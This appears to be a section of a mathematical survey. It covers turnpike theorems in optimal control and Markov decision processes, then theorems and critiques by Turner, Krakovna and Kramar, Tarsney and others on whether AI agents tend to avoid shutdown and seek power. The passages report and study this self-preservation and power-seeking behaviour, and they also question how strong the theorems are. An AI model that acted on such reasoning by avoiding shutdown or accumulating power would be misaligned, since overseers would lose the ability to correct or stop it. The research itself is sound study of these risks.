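The condition f(x,u) = 0 means that the state does not change. Trélat and Zuazua (2014) point out in *The turnpike property in finite-dimensional nonlinear optimal control* that the end conditions play no part in this static problem. Two agents with the same system and running cost therefore get the same answer, whatever their terminal targets.

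### The exponential estimate

Radner's theorem limits the number of periods that a plan spends away from the turnpike. Many control problems satisfy a sharper estimate, which limits the distance from the turnpike x̄ at each moment:

$$\|x(t)-\bar x\| \;\le\; C\left(e^{-\mu t} + e^{-\mu (T-t)}\right).$$

The constants C and μ do not depend on T. The first term is the effect of the starting state, which fades over time, and the second is the effect of the end, which is tiny until shortly before T. If μ is 1 per year, both terms are below 0.00005 at any date more than ten years after the start and more than ten years before T.

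Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove the estimate for *linear-quadratic* problems, in which f is linear and the running cost is a weighted sum of squared distances from a desired state and control. C is then proportional to the combined distance of the starting and final states from the turnpike. The same bound covers the control and the shadow prices of the state.

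The simplest example has ẋ = u and a running cost of (x − 1)² + u². The agent prefers to be at 1 and dislikes moving fast, but it has to get from 0 to 5 in 20 time units. The best steady state is x = 1 with u = 0, which costs nothing. The calculus of variations shows that u changes at the rate x − 1 along the best path, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}(x-1) = u, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}u = x-1 .$$

The steady state is a *saddle point* of these equations. If u = −(x − 1), the distance from 1 shrinks like e<sup>−t</sup>. If u = x − 1, it grows like e<sup>t</sup>. Every solution is a mixture of the two:

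$$x(t) = 1 + a\,e^{-t} + b\,e^{-(20-t)} .$$

At the start, the b term is multiplied by e<sup>−20</sup>, about two billionths, so a must be almost exactly −1 to give x = 0. By the same reasoning at the other end, b must be almost exactly 4. The best path is therefore very close to

$$x(t) = 1 - e^{-t} + 4e^{-(20-t)} .$$

The agent reaches 0.95 after 3 time units. At the midpoint it is 0.00014 from the steady state, and at time 17 it has only reached 1.20. It covers most of the distance to 5 in the last two time units. With a horizon of 200, it would approach and leave the steady state in the same way, but stay near it for 180 time units longer.

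The proof has the same structure with more variables. The state and its shadow prices together follow a linear system with as many shrinking directions as growing ones. The starting state mostly determines the shrinking part, and the final state the growing part. The rates of shrinking and growth are the paired roots that Samuelson found near the von Neumann ray.

The proof assumes that the control can eventually move the state in every direction and that every departure from the desired state is penalized. Without the second assumption, the turnpike can disappear, because a terminal target alone does not produce one. If the running cost were only u², the best way from 0 to 5 in 20 time units would be to move at a constant speed of 0.25. An agent going from 0 to −5 would move in the opposite direction from the start, so the two paths would not overlap however long the horizon. In Radner's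 economy, planners with only a terminal target did follow a common path, but because one mix of goods grew fastest.

### What the running cost decides

Suppose two agents both have the running cost (x − 1)² + u² and start at 0, but one must finish at 5 and the other at −5. At the midpoint of a 20-unit plan, they are 0.00045 apart. Now suppose both must finish at 5, but the second agent's running cost is (x − 3)² + u². At the midpoint, the first agent is at about 1 and the second at about 3. Their paths meet only at the start and end, and a longer horizon doesn't bring the midpoints closer.

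Sakamoto and Zuazua (2019), in *The turnpike property in nonlinear optimal control*, describe the solution as depending on the system and the cost function, except in thin layers at both ends of the time interval. For example, if the state decays by itself, so that ẋ = u − x, the agent that prefers to be at 1 would have to keep pushing to stay there, so its turnpike falls to 0.5.

Agents that value different things along the way need not converge on the same means, as with the wheat eater and the rice eater.

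### Dissipativity

Control theory has its own version of the value loss method, based on a concept that Jan Willems introduced in the early 1970s. In discrete time, a problem is *strictly dissipative* at the steady state (x̄, ū) if some function S of the state, bounded from below, satisfies

$$S(x_{\text{next}}) - S(x) \;\le\; \ell(x,u) - \ell(\bar x,\bar u) - \alpha(\|x-\bar x\|)$$

for every possible state and control. Here α is zero at the turnpike and rises with distance from it. If S is the value of an economy's stocks at the turnpike's prices and ℓ is the negative of utility, this is the inequality from the growth models with many goods, and α is the value loss. But S doesn't have to be a sum of prices times quantities, so the method applies to more systems.

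In the example above, S can be zero because the running cost is at least (x − 1)². A simple plan is to move to 1 in the first time unit, stay there, and move to 5 in the last. The lowest total cost of such a plan is 22.3 for any horizon, compared with 17 for the best plan. The running cost is at least 0.25 per time unit when the agent is more than 0.5 from the turnpike, so the best plan can spend at most 89 time units that far away, and it actually spends 2.8.

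Dissipativity gives a cruder result than the saddle-point method, and without further conditions it limits only the total time spent away from the turnpike. But it also works for problems that the saddle-point method can't handle, such as those in which a constraint binds at the turnpike.

Conversely, *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* (2015) proves that a turnpike at a steady state implies dissipativity there. In discrete time, Faulwasser and Grüne report that the two properties are equivalent for controllable systems if nearly optimal paths also stay close to the turnpike. In those systems, if a turnpike is robust in this sense, states can be valued in a way that makes straying from it a loss.

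### Why plans leave at the end

An agent has to leave the turnpike if its terminal target lies elsewhere. Even without a target, it may leave if it values the final state differently from the turnpike's shadow prices.

Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate this with a fishery. The density of fish, x, changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), where u is the fishing rate and can't exceed 5. The running cost is x + 2u − 2xu, so the catch, xu, lowers the cost and fishing effort raises it. The best steady state has a density of 2.75 and a fishing rate of 2.25. If the density starts lower, the agent waits for the fish to recover, and if it starts higher, the agent fishes at the maximum rate. In both cases it then holds the density at exactly 2.75.

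Shortly before the end, the agent goes back to fishing at the maximum rate, because fish left in the water after T are worth nothing to it. With these numbers, this final period of fishing lasts 0.23 time units and reduces the density to 1.68. Its length is the same whether the plan covers one time unit or a thousand.

### Planning again and again

Engineers often use *model predictive control* instead of computing one long plan and following it to the end. The controller measures the current state, computes the best plan for a fixed period ahead, carries out only the first part, and then starts again from the new state. Each plan is short enough to compute quickly, sometimes in under a millisecond, and replanning lets the controller correct for disturbances and errors in its model.

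If the fishery agent plans one time unit ahead and replans every 0.1 units, every plan ends with a spree that starts 0.77 units in. The agent replaces each plan before reaching the spree, so it keeps the density at 2.75 for as long as it operates.

The same happens to the agent that wants to reach 5. Suppose it always plans to be there H time units from now and replans continuously. The table shows where it settles, and where an agent with the same running cost settles if it always plans to be at −5.

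| Planning distance H | Always plans to reach 5 | Always plans to reach −5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.59 | −2.89 |
| 2 | 2.06 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 1.054 | 0.919 |
| 10 | 1.0004 | 0.9995 |

Neither agent ever reaches its target. With H = 10, they stay within a thousandth of each other forever, so someone who saw only their behaviour would have great difficulty telling which was which.

The postponement depends on the deadline moving with the agent. If the deadline is fixed at time 20, each new plan is shorter than the last, and the agent leaves the turnpike in time to reach 5 by the deadline. Faulwasser and Grüne's algorithm shortens the planning horizon in this way once a final date comes within range.

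Applied to the growth models, this suggests that an agent could build up resources for a goal and never use them for it. In the machine and fuel economy, the planner who wants only machines keeps an equal mix until the last step. If it always planned ten periods ahead, it would never reach a last step. It would keep expanding both stocks for instrumental reasons, and its behaviour would never show that it wanted only machines. Whether AI systems plan this way is a separate question.

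### When postponement is a virtue

Engineers want this result because a power station or chemical plant has no final date. Each plan has an end date only to keep the calculation manageable, so running the plant down at that point would be a mistake.

Faulwasser and Grüne describe these guarantees for systems that are strictly dissipative, can get close to the turnpike at a cost that doesn't grow with the horizon, and have a best attainable cost that is not too sensitive to small changes in the state. If each plan also looks far enough ahead, the controller's path is nearly optimal and has the turnpike property at least approximately. *Dissipativity in economic model predictive control* (2019) calls this outcome *practical* stability, which means the system may settle near the turnpike, as the agents in the table do, rather than exactly on it. Faulwasser and Grüne knew of no rigorous analysis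 for a controller that has to stop at a finite date, though they expected similar arguments to work.

The required planning distance can be short, but an agent that looks less far ahead can do much worse. If the fishery agent looked only 0.1 time units ahead and replanned continuously, it would always be in its final spree. The density would settle at about 1.63, and the agent would earn about half of what it could earn at 2.75. *Optimal Control of Pandemic Dynamics via Model Predictive Control* (2026) gives a more realistic case. Each plan in that model ends in a "greedy exit", reopening the economy too early because costs after the last day don't count. Repeated replanning avoids this exit if each plan covers at least 35 days.

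Designers can also remove the exit from the plans themselves by requiring every plan to end at or near the turnpike. *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?* (2020) compares this approach with controllers that have no such requirement, and with others that add a correction to the value of the final state. In the fishery, the correction would value each fish left at the end of the plan at the turnpike's price. The paper also notes that the turnpike property helps guarantee that a controller without terminal constraints can always find a next plan.

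These results can still hold when a system is subject to random disturbances. *Stability and performance of stochastic economic MPC* (2025) establishes turnpikes for such systems, given a similar condition on the cost of getting near the turnpike.

As in the growth models, mistakes about the distant future do little harm. If the agent with H = 10 were wrong about its target by one unit, its present speed would change by only 0.00009. Faulwasser and Grüne use this insensitivity to save computing time, calculating the early part of each plan finely and the rest coarsely.

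### Local turnpikes

For nonlinear systems, the exponential estimate is usually local. Trélat and Zuazua show that some path stays close to a suitable steady state for most of a long horizon and is better than any other path nearby. A very different path may be better still.

In one example with two state variables, the best steady state is unique and costs 0.5 per time unit. The system can also circle the origin at a distance of 3 at no cost, but moving onto and off the circle has a high cost. Over 100 time units, the best path near the steady state costs 52.4, while the best path overall, which circles, costs 45.7. Over 50 time units, the steady path would cost about 27 and be the better choice. In some other systems, the best long path never settles into any pattern.

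The starting state can also determine which turnpike an agent follows. Trélat and Zuazua study the system ẋ = 4x − 1.0226x³ + u with the running cost (x − 1)² + u². This problem has two equally good steady states, at about 0.06 and 1.96. If all agents have this running cost and must end at 1 after 2 time units, those that start below about 1.16 spend most of their time near the lower steady state, and those that start above about 1.17 spend most of it near the higher one.

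The same system has a third steady state at −1.93, which is much worse but takes effort to leave. An agent that starts at −2 with no terminal target stays near −1.93 if the horizon is less than about 2.3 time units, and moves to 0.06 if it is longer. Repeated replanning can therefore trap an agent. If it always plans 2 time units ahead, it never finds leaving worthwhile, however long it operates.

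Trélat and Zuazua note that dissipativity across all states, together with unique solutions, would make the local estimate global. But they consider this a very strong assumption that is hard to check in practice.

### Partial turnpikes

Sometimes only part of the state settles down. In a model of a 1,500-metre race that Trélat and Zuazua discuss, the runner's speed is nearly constant between the start and the finish, while the runner's position keeps changing. Similarly, in balanced growth, proportions stay fixed while amounts rise.

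*Partial Exponential Turnpike Phenomenon in Linear-Convex Optimal Control* (Sun and Yuan, 2026) uses "partial" in another sense, for turnpikes that exist only for some starting states. The paper does not assume that the agent can control the whole state. A turnpike is then possible only if the part the agent can't control dies away or stays constant. If that part grows or oscillates forever, the agent has no steady state to approach.

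For example, suppose the agent controls x as before, but its running cost is (x − z)² + u², where z is a feature of its surroundings that it can't change. If z shrinks towards zero, all agents share a turnpike at x = 0. If z grows without limit, there is no turnpike. If z is constant, each agent has a turnpike at its own z, so two agents with the same cost function and controls, one with z = 1 and the other with z = 3, stay 2 apart for most of any long horizon because their surroundings differ.

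## Reward functions and power in Markov decision processes

In the control problems above, agents with different running costs could settle at different steady states, however long their horizons. Turner and colleagues studied agents that value different things along the way and looked for actions that are best under more goals than the alternatives are, which is a weaker requirement than a path that all the agents share.

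The setting is a *Markov decision process* with a finite number of states and actions. In each period the agent takes an action, and the probabilities of its next state depend only on the current state and that action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and the agent collects that number in every period it spends there. All the agents face the same states and actions but have different reward functions.

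### Visit distributions and POWER

A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. The *visit distribution* of a policy π that starts in state s lists the discounted number of periods that the agent will spend in each state:

$$\mathbf f^{\pi,s}(\beta) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t\, \mathbb E[\mathbf e_{s_t}] .$$

Here **e**<sub>s<sub>t</sub></sub> is a list with a 1 for the state that the agent occupies at time t and a 0 for every other state. At β = 0.9, an agent that stays in one state forever has a count of 10 there, while one that alternates between two states has counts of 5.26 and 4.74. We multiply each state's count by its reward and add the results to get the policy's value to an agent.

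The agent's options in a state are the visit distributions it can bring about from there. If an agent can stay in either of two rooms, alternating between them forever is never strictly best, because staying in the better room is worth at least as much. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can ignore them in their proofs.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let V\*<sub>R</sub>(s,β) be the most that an agent with reward function R can get from state s. The power of the state is then an average over reward functions:

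$$\text{POWER}(s,\beta) = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\; \mathbb E_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\beta) - R(s)\,\big] .$$

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control its current state. The fraction in front turns the discounted total into an average per period, which stays finite as β approaches 1.

Suppose that the reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to a second one, the first state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the agent must instead return immediately after each visit to the second state, the first state's POWER is 0.588 at a discount factor of β = 0.9.

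A patient agent's POWER hardly changes when it makes a move it can easily undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − β, where β is the discount factor. When β is 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01.

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them rewarded only the dead end, the dead end would have the highest POWER. The theorems therefore need a definition of "most" reward functions that doesn't depend on a particular distribution.

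### Counting permutations

Suppose one action leads to a single final state and another leads to a choice of three others. The agent is rewarded only for the final state, and the four states have different rewards. There are 24 ways to assign the four rewards to the states. The highest reward is on the single state in 6 of them and on one of the other three in 18, so the second action is best in three-quarters of the assignments, whatever the four rewards are.

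We can reach the same answer without listing the cases. If an assignment makes the single state best, swapping that state's reward with the reward of any of the other three makes the second action best. The three possible swaps give three different assignments, so at least three times as many assignments favour the second action as the first.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by permuting its rewards among the states. Turner and colleagues say that one option beats another for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations strictly favour the first as strictly favour the second. This is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because an even split is enough.

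Their general theorem requires a symmetry in the environment. Suppose one door leads to a house with two rooms and another to a house with three. The agent can stay in any room or move between rooms, but it can enter each house only through that house's door. If we match the two rooms of the small house with two in the large one, every course of action in the small house has a counterpart in the large one. The options behind the second door then *contain a copy* of the options behind the first. If a reward function makes the small house better, swapping the rewards of the matched rooms gives a permutation of it that makes the large house better. Going to the large house is therefore optimal for most reward functions and also leads to more POWER for most of them. The reverse claims are false when β is strictly between 0 and 1, because the third room is strictly best for some reward functions.

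### Any discount factor, or average reward

This theorem holds for every β, but Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries it needs as hard to satisfy. A delay alone can break them. Suppose one action shuts the agent down immediately and permanently, while another leads into a corridor and, one period later, to a permanent choice between two rooms. The agent can stay in the shutdown state from the first period but can't stay in the corridor, so the second action's options don't contain a copy of shutdown.

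Let the rewards for the shutdown state, the corridor and the two rooms be 10, 9, 7 and 0 in some order. At β = 0.5, shutdown is best in 14 of the 24 orders. If the starting state also has a reward of 0 and we permute all five rewards, shutdown is best in 64 of the 120 orders. At β = 0.99, with four rewards again, shutdown is best in only 8 of the 24. Thorstad applies the theorem that covers every β to shutdown in an environment with corridors like this one, but that environment does not satisfy the theorem's condition.

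Turner and colleagues instead prove their results about shutdown for agents that maximize *average reward* per period over an endless future. Only the states that such an agent keeps visiting in the long run affect this average, so the copying condition has to hold only for these long-run outcomes, which makes it much easier to satisfy.

One consequence is that if there is more than one state where the agent could stay forever, then whichever one we pick, the agent does not end up there under most reward functions. Shutdown is such a state if the agent can't leave it, so most reward functions make it best never to enter. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a ghost kills the player if it goes one way, while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it best to stay alive, even though few resemble the game's scoring.

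The same result applies to every other place where an agent could stay. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room tends not to idle at the exact centre. The theorem therefore implies that most agents avoid closing off their options, but not that they end up in the same place, as agents on a turnpike do.

Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes continuously with the discount factor β, so an action that strictly increases POWER in the average-reward case also does so when β is close enough to 1. They leave open whether those actions are optimal for most reward functions at those values of β.

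An action that leads to more POWER may be the wrong choice for most agents. In one of the paper's small environments, as β approaches 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going northeast leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. Every long-run outcome worth choosing from the northeast state is also available from the north state. Going northeast is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because going north would be a detour for them.

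POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Anyone buying a lottery ticket could pick the winning numbers, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER based on the policies an agent knows about. By this measure, an agent can gain power just by learning how its environment works.

### Agents that do not optimize

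Real AI systems are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument applies to any decision procedure, optimal or not, whose choices change in the right way when somebody changes its settings.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" uses a version of Pac-Man in which the game can end with a ghost, a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, an agent that maximizes utility chooses a fruit in four of the six orders. Another agent is given a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost on a 1 and to a fruit otherwise. It survives for five of the six numbers, although it isn't maximizing anything. Both agents are *retargetable* from the ghost to a fruit because changing the utilities or the number can change their choice, whereas an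 agent that always goes to the ghost isn't retargetable.

Their main theorem covers decision procedures whose settings can be changed in n ways, each of which turns every choice of A into a choice of B. If the n changes always produce different settings, and those settings are allowed, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible moves. An agent that takes whichever move has the highest immediate reward can be redirected from "down" to the other moves in four ways, so at least four times as many reward functions favour one of those moves as favour "down".

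For an AI system, the settings might be the reward function its developers use in training, and the procedure includes the whole training process. Turner and Tadepalli stress that the trained system need not pursue that reward, even though the reward changed it during training.

However, developers do not pick goals at random, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore consider only the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end were both consistent with training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

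In their theorem, the agent arrives in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, and it never visited any of the states reachable from there in training. Training therefore does not restrict the rewards for these states, and swapping them produces another compatible goal. If shutdown is best under one goal, swapping its reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes carrying on better. With n such revisitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown, so nine states are enough for 90 percent.

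The discount factor β determines which states count, because a state's discounted number of visits must be greater than 1. At β = 0.5, a state where the agent can stay forever counts only if the agent can reach it in one step. Such a state can be up to 22 steps away at β = 0.9, and up to 459 at β = 0.99.

This result depends partly on the agent collecting the reward for shutdown only once. In Turner and colleagues' model, it would collect that reward in every later period. The proof also assumes that the agent learns a goal, that every compatible goal is equally likely, and that rewards are never negative. The assumption that rewards in new states can be freely permuted is especially strong, because it ignores similarities between new states and familiar ones. An agent that learned to avoid broken vases in one building would presumably avoid them in another.

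### A model with resources

None of these models has resources that an agent can use up or multiply. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, a 2016 workshop paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, comes closer to a production economy. In its model, as Tarsney (2025) describes it in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the agent allocates resources among separate regions of its environment. Rules determine how each region changes and how the resources used in one period generate new ones in the next.

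An invented example shows how agents might converge in such a setting. An agent has 10 units of resources and two periods, and each unit makes one paperclip. It can make 10 paperclips now, or use the units to clear a forest in another region, which yields 15 units next period, and make 15 paperclips then. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible would clear the forest, and so would an agent that wants diamonds, if each unit makes one diamond. An agent that values the forest at more than 5 units would not. As in Radner's economy, the first two agents act alike because the technology multiplies resources, but here they must also be indifferent to the region the resources come from.

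Tarsney objects that results of this kind depend on detailed assumptions about the environment and therefore give limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations. He makes the same objection to the theorems about Markov decision processes, which assume that the agent maximizes a discounted sum of rewards or has been trained to do so.

### From counts to predictions

All these theorems count goals or settings, so we can derive probabilities from them only if we know how likely each goal or setting is. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

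Thorstad thinks this problem undermines the argument. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add the options of blackmailing her, at −150, and murdering her, at −500, then 18 of the 24 permutations of his values make a crime the best option. Yet the added options don't make him more likely to commit a crime. In his view, the same is true of an AI system that is reasonably good at learning values and has had reasonable, if imperfect, training.

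Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is a partial reply, because it leaves out goals that don't fit the training. Some real agents have also learned the wrong goal. One learned to open chests with keys, but in places with many keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that such systems are too simple to be a guide to more capable ones. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and explained why. However, a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent.

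His second objection is that the results depend on how we divide the world into states. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it only counts sheep. With 100 sheep-counting states and three final states outside, an agent that cares only about its final state would choose Dreamland under 100 of every 103 assignments of distinct rewards. If the theorems are a good guide to behaviour, this is an easy way to make AI systems safe. It is more plausible that a capable agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case the number of states was never a good guide. Modellers would then also need a reason to represent shutdown as one state and survival as thousands, other than that they happened to draw the diagram that way.

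Even if agents would avoid shutdown, that would not establish how much power they would seek, which is the gap Thorstad finds in the instrumental convergence thesis itself. He calls the claim needed to fill it *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: many agents would probably pursue some values far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why humans could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. An agent with high POWER is well placed to reach its goals, but those goals could be benign, such as saving the whales.

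Turner and colleagues do not claim to have closed this gap. They conjecture, without proof, that when β is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) adds that power-seeking arises in a greater share of settings when more power is at stake. That result concerns how many agents would seek power, but not how much harm each would accept to get it.

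An agent can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping just by asking. Each therefore has complete power over the order. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, but he leaves open when an agent would benefit from disempowering others.

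### Instrumental divergence

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* does not use Markov decision processes. Gallow finds that rationality makes some kinds of choice more likely than others even if an agent's basic desires are random. Such agents favour choices that leave less to chance and that preserve their own desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that they may favour choices that keep options open.

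These biases do not clearly lead an agent to disempower humans. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Wanting to keep an option is also different from wanting to maximize the chance of keeping it. An agent could avoid shutting itself down without, say, imprisoning everyone who might one day switch it off.

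Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make the thesis trivial. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and with no downside, then more of it is useful by definition.

Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary, but he thinks they are informative because they imply that agents will give something up to gain power. He considers agents that maximize expected utility over a finite set of outcomes. Their goals are random in the sense that permuting the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probabilities, no range of utilities is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. An agent's options in a situation are a set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes.

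If one situation offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the larger set, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Survival often satisfies the first condition, because a living agent could usually get the same lottery as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information never reduces the set of available lotteries, since the agent can ignore it.

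### When no situation is more powerful

But in most real choices, each option gives up something that another keeps. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose in every case. A version of his proof with four outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance. The other lets it give any one outcome a 1/2 chance, leaving each of the others with a 1/6 chance. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two agents that rate every outcome either 1 or 0.

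| Option | Agent content with any of three outcomes | Agent that wants only one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Make one outcome likelier | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, and the second wants the best chance of the one good outcome. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option random agents tend to choose, so neither option counts as more powerful in general. Turner and colleagues' formula would still give each situation a number, but only after someone chooses a distribution of goals to average over.

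The difficulty largely disappears if one option offers *absolute power*, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility can do better. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, and agents may run large risks for it. With utilities from 0 to 1, an agent whose prospects are worth 0.5 would accept up to a 50 percent risk of the worst outcome for a chance of absolute power, while an agent whose prospects are already worth 0.95 would accept at most 5 percent.

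Tarsney therefore thinks that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much. It would be more useful for predicting the behaviour of AI systems with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than of systems that have to live among many others, as even the most powerful people do today. For systems in the second group, seeking power would often be risky and could mean giving up other things they want.

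## What each kind of theorem varies and holds fixed

The table compares the six groups of results. In each row, the second column lists what differs between the agents, and the third lists what they share.

| Group | What varies | What is fixed | What agents converge on | For how long | For which agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-stock targets | Terminal target | Technology, starting stocks; no running objective | Proportions of goods | All but a limited number of periods | Every target that meets Radner's conditions |
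| Consumption along the way | Starting stocks, terminal target | Technology, utility, discount factor | Amounts and proportions of goods | All but a limited number of periods | Every feasible start and target, if agents are patient enough |
| Heavy discounting | Running objective | Discount factor, possible stocks | Nothing in general | – | Some objective fits any smooth policy |
| Investment | Attitude to risk at low and moderate wealth | Market, attitude to risk at very high wealth | Share of wealth in each asset | The early part of a long plan | Every investor in the class |
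| Optimal control | Starting state, terminal target | System, running cost | A steady state | All but the start and end | Every start and target in linear-quadratic problems, often only nearby ones in others |
| Power-seeking | Whole reward function | States, actions, transition probabilities, discounting | A kind of action, such as avoiding shutdown | A single choice | At least half the permutations of any reward function |

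### Final rewards and running rewards

Most of these problems fit one formula. An agent with a horizon of T periods chooses its actions a<sub>t</sub> to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \beta^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \;+\; \beta^T\, W(s_T) .$$

The state at time t is s<sub>t</sub>, the running reward is r, and the final reward W expresses the terminal target. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012), in *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, survey the classical theorems and state the problem with either a prescribed final state or a final payoff like W. All agents in such a theorem have the same r. Turner and colleagues' agents have no final date, and their r can be any function of the state.

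An agent collects W once but r in every period. A longer horizon therefore adds periods in which agents who differ only in W want the same thing, but agents who differ in r want different things. This is why a turnpike theorem can cover every terminal target in a large class, while a theorem that lets r vary freely can't cover every reward function, because if only one action leads to some state, a large enough reward for that state makes that action best. Such a theorem can at most show how many reward functions favour each action.

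The difference between "every" and "most" grows when agents face several choices. Suppose an agent comes to four forks, at each of which 75 percent of reward functions favour the road that keeps more options open. The other 25 percent could be a different quarter each time, in which case no reward function favours keeping options open at all four. Turner and colleagues note a similar limit on their rankings of states by POWER. Most distributions of reward functions may rank B above A, and most may rank C above B, but they need not be the same distributions. A result that holds for every target avoids this problem because it describes the same agents at every date.

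### Turnpike theorems for Markov decision processes

Turnpike theorems also exist for the models that Turner and colleagues use. Shapiro's *Turnpike Planning Horizons for a Markovian Decision Model* (1968) proved that if an agent discounts the future and its horizon is long enough, its best first action would also be a best first action if the horizon were infinite. Piunovskiy's *Turnpikes and Random Walk* (2021) states the theorem for finitely many states and actions and any final reward that doesn't depend on the horizon.

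For example, suppose workers earn 1 per period in a village and 2 in a city, and moving between them takes one unpaid period. Three workers with β = 0.9 start in the village. One doesn't care where they finish, another gets a final reward of 100 for finishing in the village, and the third gets 100 for finishing in the city. If they have at least five periods left, all three should move to the city at once. The worker who wants to finish in the village moves back in the last period.

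The proof compares each finite plan with an endless one. Let V be the most that an agent can earn from each state over an endless horizon, and let D be the largest difference between V and W in any state. With n periods left, the value of each action differs from its value over an endless horizon by at most β<sup>n</sup>·D. Let Δ be the smallest amount by which a wrong action falls short of the best one over an endless horizon. A wrong action can't come out best once 2β<sup>n</sup>·D is less than Δ, which means

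$$n > \frac{\ln(2D/\Delta)}{\ln(1/\beta)} .$$

The terminal target affects this bound only through a logarithm, as in Radner's theorem and Trélat and Zuazua's exponential estimate. Doubling D adds about 7 periods to the bound when β is 0.9 and about 69 when β is 0.99.

For the worker who wants to finish in the village, D is 82 and Δ is 0.8. The bound is 51 periods, but five are enough. *Discounting, Ergodicity and Convergence for Markov Decision Processes* gives a reason for such gaps: how fast the best actions settle depends on differences in value between states, not on β alone. On the final day, being in the village is worth 100 more to this worker than being in the city. One period earlier, it is worth only 1 more, because a worker in the city can still move back.

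The three workers' shared move to the city gives little support to the instrumental convergence thesis. They go for the wages, which they value equally, and the move does not help the second worker to finish in the village. Shapiro's theorem would still hold if the wages were higher in a place that closed off most of their later options. The theorem therefore shows that agents with the same running reward can ignore a distant final reward at first, but not that they would seek the means to obtain it.

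### Ties and discount factors

The theorem is most informative when an endless plan has only one best first action. If two actions tie, a change in the very distant future can decide between them. *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues, 2005) uses the example of an owner trying to sell an asset. Suppose that each period brings an offer of 1 or 2 with equal probability, that holding the asset for another period costs 0.35, and that β is 0.9. Refusing an offer of 1 is then worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.35, or exactly 1, so the owner is indifferent. If the holding cost will fall slightly in a hundred years, the owner should refuse an offer of 1 today, though the gain is minute.

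Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues report that when the best first action is unique, there is a *forecast horizon*, a date such that no information about later periods can change that action. This result is broader than Shapiro's because the running rewards and transition probabilities after that date can vary, as well as the final reward. Two agents whose running rewards differ only in the distant future may therefore have the same best action now.

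A planner can check for such agreement. *Discovery of Optimal Solution Horizons in Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Neustroev, de Weerdt and Verzijlbergh, 2019) describes a test that Hopp proposed in 1989. The planner cuts the problem off at some date, replaces everything afterwards with a final reward, and solves the problem for every final reward that could arise. If the best first action is always the same, it is also best for the original problem. Otherwise, the planner tries a later date.

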